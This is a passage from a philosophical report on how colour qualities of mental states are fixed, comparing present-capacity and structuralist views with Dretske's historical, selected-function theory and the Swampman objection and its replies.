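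A defender of that reading might object that the adapter does the discriminating, since it has to distinguish red from green before it can send different signals. But eyes also do some of the discriminating, because their receptors respond differently to different wavelengths before any signal reaches the brain. The defender could allow only adapters that do what Ana's eyes did, but would then have to explain why her eyes set the standard.

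### Six states on a ring

The similarities among the states might narrow the choice. Suppose the six states are equally spaced on a ring, so that state 1 is next to states 2 and 6 and opposite state 4. Red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple form another ring in that order, and we can assume for simplicity that they are equally spaced too.

An adapter pairs each of the six hues with a different state. It can pair red with any of six states, orange with any of the remaining five, and so on, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible pairings, and all of them allow discrimination.

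Most pairings scramble the similarities. If red produces state 1, orange state 4 and yellow state 2, then red has an effect more like yellow's than like orange's. To preserve the order of similarities, neighbouring hues must produce neighbouring states. Red can still go with any of the six states, but orange must then go with one of the two states beside it, and that choice determines the rest. This leaves 6 × 2 = 12 pairings. Six come from rotating one ring against the other, and the remaining six from flipping it over before rotating it.

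Unequal spacing can reduce the 12 to one. Suppose the gaps between neighbouring hues, going round from red, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 just noticeable steps, and the gaps between the states match them. Red and orange are the closest pair, and orange and yellow are the next closest. Orange is the only hue in both pairs, so these two distances identify the states for red, orange and yellow. Green and blue are the only hues exactly four steps apart, and green is closer to red, so their states can be identified too. Purple gets the remaining state.

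A present-capacity theorist could therefore say that the right adapter is the one that preserves similarities. Human colours may be irregular enough that only one adapter would preserve them. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe human colour space as an asymmetric cone, partly because some hues can appear darker than others. But if the states are noisy, several pairings may fit almost equally well. Even an exact match to the colours would not show that the states are colour qualities, since six smells that differed from one another by the same amounts would match just as well.

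### Would a symmetric space fold over?

Rosenthal deals with symmetry differently. He argues that if a quality space has an axis of symmetry, the relations on one side are identical to those on the other, so the space represents the qualities on the two sides as identical too. One side would then be redundant, and the space would "in effect fold over on itself".

He makes this claim while arguing that one person's qualities could not be undetectably inverted relative to another's. In an asymmetric space, inverting the qualities would change the relations among them, and tests of discrimination could reveal the inversion. In a symmetric space, he thinks, there would be no second set of qualities to swap with the first.

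The equally spaced ring is a problem for this claim. If the ring is folded along the line from red to green, orange lands on purple and yellow lands on blue. But the perceiver can tell orange from purple, and Rosenthal also holds that stimuli a perceiver can discriminate must elicit different qualities, so the two claims cannot both be true of this perceiver. Every hue on the ring has the same pattern of relations, with two hues one step away, two hues two steps away and one opposite. If having the same relations made qualities identical, the perceiver would have one colour quality instead of six.

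Rosenthal should keep the principle about discrimination, because his whole method depends on it. Two places in a space can be distinct even though the same description fits both, as with the corners of an equilateral triangle. His procedure gives distinguishable hues different places, so it would not fold the ring of hues either.

Rosenthal's definition of a quality rules out inversion without folding. If two people each have a state that enables them to tell orange things from neighbouring shades, both states are mental orange. The definition also identifies each place on the ring, as long as the perceiver has eyes. In the isolated cortex, where no colours produce the states, it leaves all 12 pairings open.

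### The easiest repair and the old connection

The theorist could choose whichever adapter would be the easiest repair. Ana's optic nerves still end behind her eye sockets, so the smallest change that would let her sort cards again might be to attach eyes like the ones she lost. This criterion depends only on her present body and surroundings, and it gives the same answer for Swamp-Ana.

But which repair is easiest depends on what is available. Suppose the hospital has no donor eyes but stocks a camera that plugs into the optic nerve and sends the signals for green when it detects red. The easiest repair would then swap Ana's colours. Yet it is hard to believe that the delivery of these cameras changed the quality of her states. The theorist could measure ease by the amount of physical change rather than by availability. For a cortex in a dish, though, many ways of attaching an input might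 require about the same amount of change.

Most people would probably choose the adapter that reproduces the old connection, so that if red light used to cause state 1, it does so again. This works even for an equally spaced ring, where structure alone leaves 12 choices, and it fits the word "restored".

It also makes Ana's qualities depend on her past. Swamp-Ana has the same cortex but has never had eyes, so there is no old connection to restore. If that difference explains why Ana's states have colour qualities and Swamp-Ana's do not, the view is historical, even though it is stated in terms of what Ana could do now. Its defenders would also have to say how long a connection must last before it counts. Ned Block's "Inverted Earth", in which a traveller goes to live among things with swapped colours, raises the same question.

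### Order without a connection

A theorist who doesn't want to choose an adapter can adopt the internal-order reading, on which Ana's states need no connection to colours. The closest existing views are structuralist. Structuralists describe each experience by its relations to other experiences and look for patterns of brain activity with matching relations. For example, the pattern for blue should be more like the pattern for purple than like the pattern for orange.

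Paßler and Doerig discuss a 2009 study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger that compared activity in several visual areas with the colour circle based on people's judgements. Activity in the area V4 matched the circle best. A local version of structuralism holds that relations within a sensory area are enough to determine what an experience is like. If so, an isolated cortex could have the structure needed for colour qualities, whether or not it was conscious of them.

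However, the same states can be ordered in more than one way. The six states might form a ring when compared by their patterns of activity and a line when compared by their average firing rates. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, point out more generally that any set of qualities can satisfy the axioms of incompatible mathematical structures. They give an example from topology, where one can treat every subset of the qualities as a region of the space or allow only a few chosen subsets. Both choices satisfy the axioms, and neither requires any knowledge of experience.

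Kleiner and Ludwig propose that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure is not preserved. This criterion might help researchers who can ask people about their experiences, but it is less useful for studying an isolated cortex, which cannot report anything.

Paßler and Doerig look instead at whether the rest of the brain uses the structure. Researchers use people's reports and other behaviour to learn how experiences are related. Paßler and Doerig argue that these reports can reveal a structure in the brain only if that structure influences them in a way that preserves its relations. They turn this requirement into four criteria.

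Sensitivity requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. Later processing is not sensitive to the physical arrangement of cells in the visual cortex, because moving a cell would make no difference if it kept all its connections. Organization requires the effects to be systematic, so that small changes in the structure make small differences. Paul Revere's signal of one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea was not organized in this sense, but a lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would have been.

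Exploitation requires later processes to use the relations among the states. V4 might fail this test even though it matches the colour circle so well. If the next stage registers only the strongest signal, it loses the overlap between the patterns for red and orange, and orange becomes as different from red as from blue. Paßler and Doerig cite a recent proposal that colour processing works this way. If the ring worked this way too, its six signals would all be equally different. An adapter would have no order to disturb, so all 720 pairings would preserve the signals' similarities.

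The remaining criterion, contextualization, concerns what the system uses the structure for. Colours can be arranged by how red or green and how yellow or blue they are, and emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. Paßler and Doerig argue that two groups of neurons with these two-dimensional structures could in principle swap functions if someone rewired their inputs and outputs. The structure alone would then not determine whether a state belongs to colour vision or to emotion.

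A local structuralist can answer that real colour space has a third dimension and an irregular shape, so it may not match the space of emotions closely enough for the exchange to work. That is a fair criticism of the example, but the problem remains because nothing rules out two different kinds of state with the same structure. The argument from reports is weaker. It shows what structuralists have to assume to test their theory, but leaves open whether a structure that nothing uses could still determine qualities.

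The isolated cortex fails Paßler and Doerig's criteria because no later processes use its states. Eyeless Ana is harder to judge. The rest of her brain could still use relations among her colour states, but it may rarely do so now that no colour signals arrive from outside. Paßler and Doerig require a structure to be in use, not merely usable, so she might gradually stop meeting their criteria.

Other structuralists give memory a central role. They propose that seeing red feels as it does partly because the brain has an implicit memory of how red relates to other experiences. A person can use this memory, like a skill, without being able to describe it. The memory may depend on frontal areas that have learned how the sensory areas are organized. Ana could keep it after losing her eyes, but an isolated visual cortex would lack it.

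The proposal appeals to memory, but it is not a historical view, because it concerns the information the brain stores now. Swamp-Ana has a physical copy of the information Ana acquired by learning. The proposal is also mainly about how experiences feel. The sensory areas already code colours in an ordered way, so the isolated cortex might still have colour qualities it is not conscious of.

We could also choose an adapter by looking at how Ana's brain uses her states. If a state would lead her to say "crimson" and reach for the crimson ink, the right adapter could be the one that makes crimson cards cause that state. Swamp-Ana is disposed to act in the same way, so she would have the same qualities as Ana. This method would not help with the isolated cortex, because its states do not lead to any actions.

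But this proposal assumes that saying "crimson" and reaching for that ink are the right responses to a crimson card. Ana learned the word and the trade, which would explain why those responses are right for her. Swamp-Ana learned neither, and on Davidson's view the word means nothing when she says it. The present-capacity theorist could reply that reaching for the ink is right because the ink matches the card. That works only if Swamp-Ana's present dispositions make matching the card the aim of what she does.

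## Theories that fix a quality by what it was selected to indicate

A historical theorist can explain why matching the card is the right response for Ana without appealing to her present dispositions. Evolution shaped her visual system to respond to the colours of things, and her training taught her what to do when she sees them. Both facts remain true after she loses her eyes. Swamp-Ana has no evolutionary history or training to make her responses right or wrong. The historical explanation depends on the idea of a selected function.

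### Selected functions

A selected function of a trait or state is an effect that led evolution, learning or training to favour it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain mental content by functions generally understand functions this way and accept other natural processes of selection besides evolution.

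Some marine bacteria contain magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. Bacteria with these magnets survived better than those without. Feser (2010) recounts that the philosopher Fred Dretske used these bacteria in 1986 to show that a sensor can have a function that no designer gave it.

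Learning can give a state a function within one lifetime. Suppose that when Ana was an apprentice, the crimson on her sheets sometimes came out slightly orange because the press was laying down too much yellow ink. At first, the shift put her in a slightly different visual state that didn't affect what she did. After several spoiled jobs, she began turning the yellow down whenever that state occurred. The state now leads her to turn the yellow down because it occurred when there was too much yellow ink, so learning has given it the function of indicating too much yellow. If a failing lamp had caused the same shift, the state could have acquired a different function.

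### From indicating a colour to having a quality

Dretske set out the best-known historical theory of experience in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He starts with the example of a thermometer, whose mercury indicates the temperature because its level varies with it. The mercury can indicate other things too. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, points out that long spells below freezing may indicate that sweater sales will rise. But a thermometer does not represent sweater sales, because nobody makes thermometers to indicate them. On Dretske's definition, a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property, and it performs this function by going into different states for different values of the property.

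People give thermometers their functions, but Dretske argues that the senses got theirs from evolution, because having information about their surroundings helped animals. Ana's colour vision has the function of indicating the colours of surfaces, and one of its states serves to indicate crimson. That state therefore represents crimson even when something else causes it.

Dretske's *Experience as Representation* holds that the qualities that distinguish one type of experience from another are the properties that the experiences represent things as having. He therefore locates the quality in the card, whereas this report defines a mental quality as a property of the perceiver's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) notes that this choice matters little, since one can also speak of the state's property of representing crimson. On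 Dretske's theory, then, a visual state has the quality of mental crimson because it has the evolved function of indicating crimson.

Berger and Rosenthal also hold that mental crimson represents crimson, but they explain this by what the state enables Ana to discriminate now. For Dretske, the state's function determines its quality, and her present discriminations are evidence of that quality.

Dretske applies the theory to a parasite that attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is at almost exactly 18°C. On this theory, the quality of the parasite's experience is the property of being at 18°C, so anyone who wants to know that quality should examine the host, not the parasite. McIntyre objects that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, although it has only one temperature. Dretske could answer that one hand misrepresents the water, or that skin evolved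 to indicate the gain and loss of heat, which does differ between the hands. Either answer would meet the objection, but choosing between them requires knowing exactly what skin evolved to indicate.

The theory also needs to explain why people don't experience everything that their visual systems represent. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, mentions "zero-crossings", a feature of the image that early vision may use to find edges. People may have evolved states that represent zero-crossings, but nobody experiences zero-crossings or can learn to form beliefs from those states. Dretske therefore counts an evolved state as an experience only if it can supply information to thought. Someone who separates quality from consciousness could say that a state's function determines its quality, while its link to thought determines whether the perceiver is conscious of that quality.

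### Why experience has to come from evolution

Dretske distinguishes experiencing something from having a thought about it by the source of their functions. Experiences get their functions from evolution, and he calls these functions "systemic". Thoughts get theirs from learning, and he calls these "acquired". A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Birds, bees and babies can likewise see movement without having the concept of movement.

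He compares learning to marking the dial of a speedometer. The needle on a blank dial already varies with the car's speed, but the driver cannot use it until someone adds the numbers. Similarly, most people can experience hundreds of colours but have concepts for only a few dozen. When Ana learned to recognise too much yellow, she added a mark to the dial. Her training changed what she thinks when she sees the sheet but did not give her a new colour quality.

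On Dretske's theory, then, learning alone cannot supply a quality. Young and colleagues discussed people who could not smell an odorant until they had been exposed to it repeatedly. If the exposure created a new state whose only function came from learning, Dretske would have to classify it as a kind of thought. That seems wrong, because these people might smell something they had no idea how to describe.

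Dretske could answer in two ways. The exposure may have connected an existing, evolved state to thought for the first time, in which case the quality did not come from learning. Or the new state may get its function from the sense as a whole. Just as a thermometer maker does not have to consider every temperature separately, evolution may have favoured a sense of smell that indicates odorants in general, including ones that no ancestor ever met. The second answer allows for new qualities, but it makes evolved functions harder to distinguish from learned ones, because evolution also favoured brains that learn.

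*Teleosemantics and Swampman* develops a theory that combines evolutionary history with learning. It compares the cerebral cortex to a machine that takes a mould of any object put into it and makes a small plastic copy. What a copy represents depends both on which object served as the template and on what the designers meant the machine to copy. If they meant it to copy shapes, a white copy of a brown hat does not misrepresent the hat's colour. In the cortex, evolution supplied the design and learning supplies the templates, even for cells in the early visual areas. The paper is about what mental states represent. If its theory also applied to qualities, Ana could acquire a quality by learning, but only because evolution had given her a brain that learns this way.

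Dretske's restriction to evolved functions gives his theory an advantage in Block's story of Inverted Earth. *Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013) describes a traveller who is taken there while asleep and fitted with a device that swaps colour signals. Ripe tomatoes are green there, but the device makes them cause the state that red things caused at home, and the traveller never notices a difference. If a state represented whatever currently causes it, the traveller would eventually see the tomatoes as green. On Dretske's theory, the state keeps the function it evolved on Earth, so the traveller still sees the green tomatoes as red.

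### How a state can be wrong

Dretske appeals to functions mainly because indication alone cannot account for error. If a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ringing does not indicate that someone is pressing the button, because nobody is. People in the house will still take it to mean that someone is at the door, because they are relying on the bell's function, which it keeps even when it malfunctions.

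The same problem arises for colour. Suppose a white card under a red lamp puts Ana into the visual state that a red card causes in daylight. If the state represented everything it reliably occurs with, it would represent "red in daylight or white under a red lamp", and so could never misrepresent the white card. A historical theorist can say that the state represents red because evolution favoured it for occurring when red surfaces were present. On this view, the state misrepresents the white card under the lamp as red.

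After-images are a more puzzling illusion, because there may be no object whose colour is misperceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bertie, who experiences a green after-image when a red flash bulb goes off. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Some philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, concluded that people in such cases are aware of nonphysical green objects.

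Dretske avoids this conclusion by comparing experience with radar. A faulty radar screen can show an aircraft approaching from the east when the sky is empty, because the blip is the kind that such an aircraft produces when the equipment is working. The flash puts Bertie in a state whose function is to indicate green, so the state represents something green even though nothing green is there. Its quality is the same as when he looks at a lime, because its function is the same.

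The possibility of misrepresentation is a good reason to require more than indication, but the further requirement need not be historical. Berger and Rosenthal count a red quality as inaccurate whenever it does not result from a corresponding instance of red, and Tye appeals to what would cause a state in optimal conditions. The historical theorist has to show that selection identifies the correct cause better than these nonhistorical standards do.

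Selection may not settle which one thing a sensor has the function of indicating. If someone holds a bar magnet near the bacteria, it can lead them up into water that kills them. One could say that the sensor's function is to indicate water with little oxygen, and that it has failed here. One could also say that its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which it has done correctly. The bacteria's ancestors benefited because the field's direction was correlated with the location of such water, so their survival fits both descriptions. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt, in an earlier book, to produce representation by combining correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

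The theory also has trouble with errors that everyone always makes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is coloured and that colour experience is therefore always mistaken. A state could hardly have helped our ancestors by indicating green if nothing had ever been green. Dretske can therefore explain an illusion of green only if some things are, or were, green.

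### The car that nobody made

Dretske accepts that Swampman has no experiences. In *Naturalizing the Mind* he describes two physically indistinguishable brains with different histories and writes that "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not." On his theory, a state has an experiential quality only if it represents something, it represents something only if it has the function of indicating it, and it has that function only if it has the right history. Swampman's visual states have no such history, so they have no function and represent nothing.

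To make this easier to accept, Dretske imagines a whirlwind that by chance assembles an exact duplicate of his car, a Toyota Tercel. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports his view that the needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge may move as the real car's does, but does not represent the fuel, because it does not have the function of indicating how much is in the tank. If the needle stuck at half when the tank was full, the gauge would not be broken, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. Dretske invites his readers to judge Swampman in the same way.

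Dretske admits that many people find it obvious that physical duplicates must have the same experiences. According to Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, his main reply is that the best materialist theories of experience conflict with this conviction. He also tries to weaken the conviction with the example of a car's fuel gauge. Someone might assume without thinking that every duplicate of a fuel gauge is a fuel gauge, and then realise that being a gauge depends on the object's past. Skokowski describes a further argument, about self-knowledge. To be aware of having an experience of red, a person needs the concept of red, and Dretske thinks that having a concept depends on the person's past. Swampman has no past, so on this view his saying "I see red" is no evidence that he has the experience.

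The fuel gauge example supports a link between function and representation better than it supports one between function and quality. The duplicate gauge has no function, but its needle moves just as the original's does. A present-capacity theorist will say that mental crimson is more like the needle's movement than like the gauge's function.

The theory also weakens the connection between a quality and what it enables a perceiver to do. When Ana reaches for the crimson card, her present brain state is enough to move her arm. Bourget and Mendelovici object that a quality that depends partly on evolution cannot be an immediate cause of her reaching. Dretske accepts this, but says that a state's function can still help explain why the state tends to occur when red things are present. That would explain how Ana came to be able to sort cards, but on Rosenthal's view mental qualities enable her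 to sort them now.

Dretske's verdict on Swampman is harsher than Davidson's because Dretske separates evolved from learned functions. Davidson allowed that Swampman might come to have thoughts after interacting with the world for long enough. On a strict reading of Dretske's theory, Swampman could live for fifty years and acquire states with learned functions, yet still have no colour experiences, because none of his visual states would have an evolved function.

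### Lycan's looser version

The philosopher William Lycan defends a similar but less specific theory. According to Bourget and Mendelovici, he takes a broadly evolutionary approach to what perceptual states represent, but does not adopt a particular account of the relation between a state and the property it represents. He therefore does not specify how much selection a state needs, or whether learning could take the place of evolution.

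Lycan also holds that a quality depends partly on which sense is involved. Ned Block pointed out that hearing a sound as coming from overhead differs from seeing something overhead, although both experiences represent the same location. Dretske and Tye reply that the experiences also represent different things, since only the auditory one represents loudness. Lycan can say that the two represent the location in different ways. He thinks a state's role in the perceiver's mental life makes the representation visual or auditory, though he does not specify that role. Within a single sense, what the state represents determines the quality.

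He has explicitly defended the view that molecular duplicates can experience different qualities. That alone does not make him a historical theorist, because the duplicates might differ only in their present surroundings. But his evolutionary approach to representation makes what a state represents depend on the past. If a state can represent a colour only because of evolution, then Swampman's states represent no colour, even if they work as visual states do.

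### Blue, purple and green

In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Adam Pautz raises an objection that does not depend on intuitions about Swampman or other duplicates. He asks the reader to imagine seeing something blue, then something purple, then something green. The experience of blue is more like that of purple than that of green. If these qualities are just the properties that the experiences have the function of indicating, their similarities should come from similarities among those properties.

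For colour, Dretske takes the property to be a type of reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. But the reflectances of blue surfaces are at least as similar to those of green surfaces as to those of purple ones, and if anything more similar. The activity that Brouwer and Heeger measured in area V4 fits colour experiences much better, because it follows the colour circle.

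Pautz finds the same mismatch in other senses. Smells that seem alike can come from chemicals that are not much alike, while patterns of activity in the olfactory system match the perceived similarities. He cites comparable results for taste. In hearing, ratios between perceived loudness levels do not match ratios between the sounds' physical properties.

Pautz needs cases in which brain states and external properties are ordered differently, to test which order the experiences follow. Showing that experience changes whenever the brain does would not be enough, because that correlation fits both kinds of theory. When a person looks from a yellow thing to a blue one, their brain state changes, but so does the colour it has the function of indicating.

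His example of Maxwell and Twin Maxwell applies the result to selected functions. The two sort the same surface differently, but on Dretske's theory their states have the same function and therefore the same quality. If internal processing determines how colours look, the qualities differ.

A defender of Dretske can say that colour vision evolved to indicate something more complicated than overall reflectance. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert proposed in 2003 that colour experiences represent surfaces as having certain proportions of reddish, yellowish, greenish and bluish components, each of which is a physical property. Purple then resembles blue because both have a bluish component. This proposal fits the similarities we see, but the components form natural groups only in relation to eyes and brains like ours, so Pautz can reply that the similarities still come from the perceiver.

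The defender might instead deny that similar experiences must represent similar properties. *In Defense of the Armchair* replies in this way for naive realism, the view that perceivers are directly aware of the qualities of external things, arguing that empirical objections to the view need philosophical premises that naive realists already reject. Dretske could likewise say that V4 explains why people find blue and purple alike, but that the function of each state still determines its quality. But then orange's resemblance to red would no longer be part of what mental orange is. Anyone who identifies qualities by their places in a quality space would find that hard to accept.

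In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein defend theories like Dretske's against Pautz. They do not believe that these theories are true, but they find it plausible that experiences represent features of the external world. Pautz (2014) replies in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* that such theories conflict with decades of research on perception and the brain.

If Pautz is right about colour, his evidence counts against identifying qualities with external properties, but it does not rule out a role for history. Evolution may have favoured brains that group blue with purple, and a historical theorist could then say that a state's quality depends on the place evolution gave it in this ordering. The people in Brouwer and Heeger's study had both the ordering and the evolutionary past, so the results cannot show whether the ordering alone would fix the quality. This revised theory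 would also imply that Maxwell's and his twin's states differ in quality, because evolution gave those states different places.

Pautz acknowledges that a theory based on the brain alone has more difficulty with shape than with colour. When we see a tomato, we experience something round, but nothing about a pattern of firing neurons seems to connect it with roundness rather than with some other shape. On a theory like Dretske's, the connection is that the pattern has the function of indicating round things. Dretske extends this explanation from shape to colour, while Pautz starts from the evidence about colour and concludes that the brain determines both. A theorist could instead hold that functions fix the qualities of shape and internal processing fixes those of colour, but would then have to explain how a tomato can look red and round in a single experience.

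## Whether Swampman refutes the historical theories

If Swampman sees colours and shapes as Davidson did, selected functions fix the qualities of neither, because he has no selected functions. Critics of historical theories therefore use him as a counterexample. Their argument has three premises:

1. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of Davidson.
2. None of Swampman's states has a selected function.
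3. Swampman's visual states have colour qualities.

It follows that a state can have a colour quality without having a selected function. This conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that Swampman is a duplicate of Davidson. That claim supports the premise that Swampman has colour qualities, since it is hard to see why he would lack them if his eyes, brain and behaviour are just like Davidson's.

The conclusion is also fairly narrow, because Swampman is a problem only for theories like Dretske's, on which a state without a selected function has no quality at all. A different theory could say that selection fixes a state's quality wherever there has been selection, and that something else fixes it otherwise. Tye once proposed a rule of this form for what experiences represent, and Swampman is not a counterexample to it.

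### Could there be such a duplicate?

Millikan offers, as "comic relief", a doubt about whether Swampman is possible. Cells build large molecules such as haemoglobin through long chains of reactions that need the right catalysts at the right moments. The molecules do not form just because the right amino acids collide. Physics seems to allow another route, because its basic laws work equally well in reverse. If Davidson's body could rot into the swamp, the swamp could in principle turn back into his body. But a Swampman formed this way might go on running backwards. His cells would get younger, light would stream out of his eyes, and he would remember what he was about to do.

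This is a problem for one way of making Swampman, but the thought experiment requires only that his molecules end up with the positions and velocities that Davidson's had. A body in that state would run forwards, as Davidson's did, however the molecules got there.

The premise that Swampman has no selected functions is hard to dispute, since lightning created him without any selection. Millikan remarks that making good cannibal soup would be as much the function of his brain as thinking. Some theorists count learning as a kind of selection, and Swampman may begin to learn within minutes. The critic can avoid this objection by showing him the red cards immediately, before he has learned anything.

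Most of the dispute is therefore about whether Swampman has colour qualities. His behaviour cannot settle it, because both sides expect him to sort the cards. The critic relies on the conviction that nothing is missing from Swampman's experience.

David Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) discusses an attempt by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson to strengthen a similar conviction about beliefs. They imagine surgeons using silicon implants to help patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. One night, stray molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect copy of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had no history of selection, because it does everything the patient wanted.

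We can adapt the example to colour. Suppose damage to area V4 leaves Ana unable to tell the red cards apart, and an implant that formed by chance restores the ability. If she says that the cards look just as they used to, it would be strange to tell her that they only seem to. The historical theorist may not have to, because the implant works inside an evolved brain, and one could argue that it takes over the function of the part it replaces. This reply is not available for Swampman, because he has no evolved parts.

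### The reply from fiction

Dretske accepts that Swampman has no experiences. Another reply, from Millikan, Karen Neander and Papineau, is that an imaginary creature cannot refute a theory of what representation is in the actual world. They were defending teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. Whether the reply also works for qualities is a separate question.

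Papineau compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. People pick out water by its familiar features, such as being colourless, odourless, tasteless and drinkable, and chemists found that H₂O is what has these features. Chemists would not treat an imaginary story about another substance, XYZ, with the same features as evidence against the formula. Similarly, people pick out beliefs by their typical causes and effects, which Papineau calls the role of belief. His theory is that states with selected functions fill this role in the actual world, which is compatible with Swampman because the case shows only that other states might fill it in an imaginary world.

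Papineau thinks scientists can sometimes dismiss a few awkward cases for the sake of a simpler theory, as they might with rare molecules of heavy water. But if there were many actual Swamppeople, his theory would be false.

The reply protects the theory partly by weakening its claim. In 2001 Papineau left open whether Swampman has beliefs. Swampman does have them if "belief" refers to whatever fills the causal role of belief in the situation under discussion, but Papineau's central claim was only about what fills that role in the actual world. The corresponding claim about colour would be that the states that now play the role of mental crimson all have selected functions. A present-capacity theorist can accept that about people and other animals, since their colour vision evolved. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly complained in 2002 that Papineau's theory had become little different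 from one that defines beliefs by their causal roles.

A historical theorist who disagrees with the present-capacity view has to say that having a certain function is part of what mental crimson is. Swampman would then have only an imitation of mental crimson, just as XYZ is an imitation of water. But the theorist needs to argue that functions are related to qualities as H₂O is to water.

### Schulte's objection

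Peter Schulte, who is sympathetic to teleosemantics, argued in 2020 that the comparison with water fails even for representation. A description can pick out water without stating what makes it water, as "the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface" does. Being H₂O is a better candidate for what makes it water, because its molecular structure explains the features by which people recognise it.

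People recognise representation by what a state does, such as leading someone to take an umbrella when it is raining. Schulte argues that past selection does not explain these present dispositions in the way that molecular structure explains the features of water. Swampman has the same dispositions as Davidson but shares none of his history, so the explanation should be something they do share.

Schulte suggests that defenders of teleosemantics should appeal to correctness instead. He proposes that the everyday idea of representation includes a standard that true judgements meet and false ones don't, and that past selection explains where this standard comes from. Papineau replies that theories that don't appeal to history can also distinguish true judgements from false ones, so they can supply such a standard.

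### What makes representation a kind

Papineau's main answer, published in 2022, starts with natural kinds, such as water, tigers and stars, whose members share many properties. If something has the boiling point of water, for example, we can expect it to have water's density too, although neither property causes the other. When properties regularly occur together without causing one another, they probably have a common cause. Papineau therefore looks for a single property that explains why the others occur together, and identifies the kind with that property.

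For water, this property is inside each sample, but for other kinds it lies in the past. All copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same words in the same order because they derive from one original. Tigers have so much in common because they descend from the same founding population. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop because natural selection separately fitted each of them to catch insects in the air, not because they share an origin. Papineau calls a group like this a functional kind.

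He argues that representation is a functional kind too, because representational systems in very different animals tend to share five features:

- An internal state stands in for some condition outside the animal and prompts behaviour that suits it.
- The system has a range of such states for a range of conditions, as a frog has for insects in different directions.
- The same state can occur in response to varied stimuli, so a monkey can recognise a leopard from different angles and in different light.
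- Early states, such as those for edges and distances, help to produce later ones, such as those for solid shapes.
- Learning adjusts what sets off each state and what the animal then does.

A system with one of these features usually has the rest. Animals did not inherit the whole set from one ancestor, since sophisticated eyes alone evolved separately dozens of times. Papineau thinks these features occur together because natural selection kept favouring animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. He concludes that to represent something is to have a state that selection shaped for this purpose.

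Papineau can agree with Schulte that something inside Swampman explains how he sorts the cards. But he thinks the nature of a kind has to explain why the same features occur together in frogs, monkeys and people. Common selection explains this, whereas Swampman's molecules do not. So Papineau now denies that Swampman represents anything, a question he left open in 2001.

Millikan used a similar idea against Swampman in 1996. She thinks of a kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that studying some of them teaches us about the others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and face similar pressures. Swampman has no such connection to people in general. If people salivate, we can infer that Swampman will too, but only because he happens to be a duplicate of Davidson. Lightning could just as well have produced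 something slightly less human, and a series of small changes would lead to a starfish or the Eiffel Tower.

However, Millikan accepts that Davidson and Swampman briefly belong to a kind of their own, because they have the same inner constitution. If mental crimson depends on that constitution, Swampman has it too. The argument from kinds therefore helps a historical theorist only if colour qualities are among the kinds whose members belong together because of their history, and neither Millikan nor Papineau tries to show this.

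### The first animal with a new state

The reply from fiction assumes there are no real Swamppeople. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that evolution has produced many creatures in a similar position. Some animal was the first to have a representation. Suppose a chance mutation gave this animal a new internal state that occurred whenever a snake was near and made the animal run away. It lived longer than its rivals and had many offspring, which inherited the state and ran from snakes just as their parent had.

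The state has a one-generation history of selection in the offspring and none in the parent. Teleosemantics therefore implies that the offspring represent snakes and the parent does not, even though they respond to snakes in the same way. Peters adds that every new type of representation must have begun with such an animal, so these cases are too common to dismiss as exceptions.

Unlike Swampman, the animal has ancestors, and it is not a physical duplicate of its offspring. Peters thinks neither difference matters, because the ancestors did not have the new state and the physical differences do not affect how the animals respond to snakes. For those who still want a duplicate, he suggests comparing one individual before and after learning. Suppose an animal already responds well to snakes by luck, and learning then favours the response because it works. The animal could be physically the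 same before and after, but its state would have a selected function only afterwards.

This version is less convincing, because learning usually changes the brain. Ana started turning the yellow down only after several spoiled jobs had changed how she responded. Peters needs a case in which learning preserves a response and alters nothing else. Even if such a case exists, it does not affect Dretske's theory of qualities, in which experiences get their functions only from evolution.

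One could also object that evolution is gradual, so no animal was the first to represent anything. Peters replies that some state must have been the first, however little it differed from the states before it. This reply assumes a sharp line between representing and not representing. But even if the line is blurred, some animals had useful new states with almost no history of selection for them.

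A historical theorist might say instead that new states can get their content from older parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this, so the desire has no history of selection, but the concepts that make it up may have one. This doesn't explain the first representation, which had no older parts, but it could help explain new colour qualities in a species that already sees colours.

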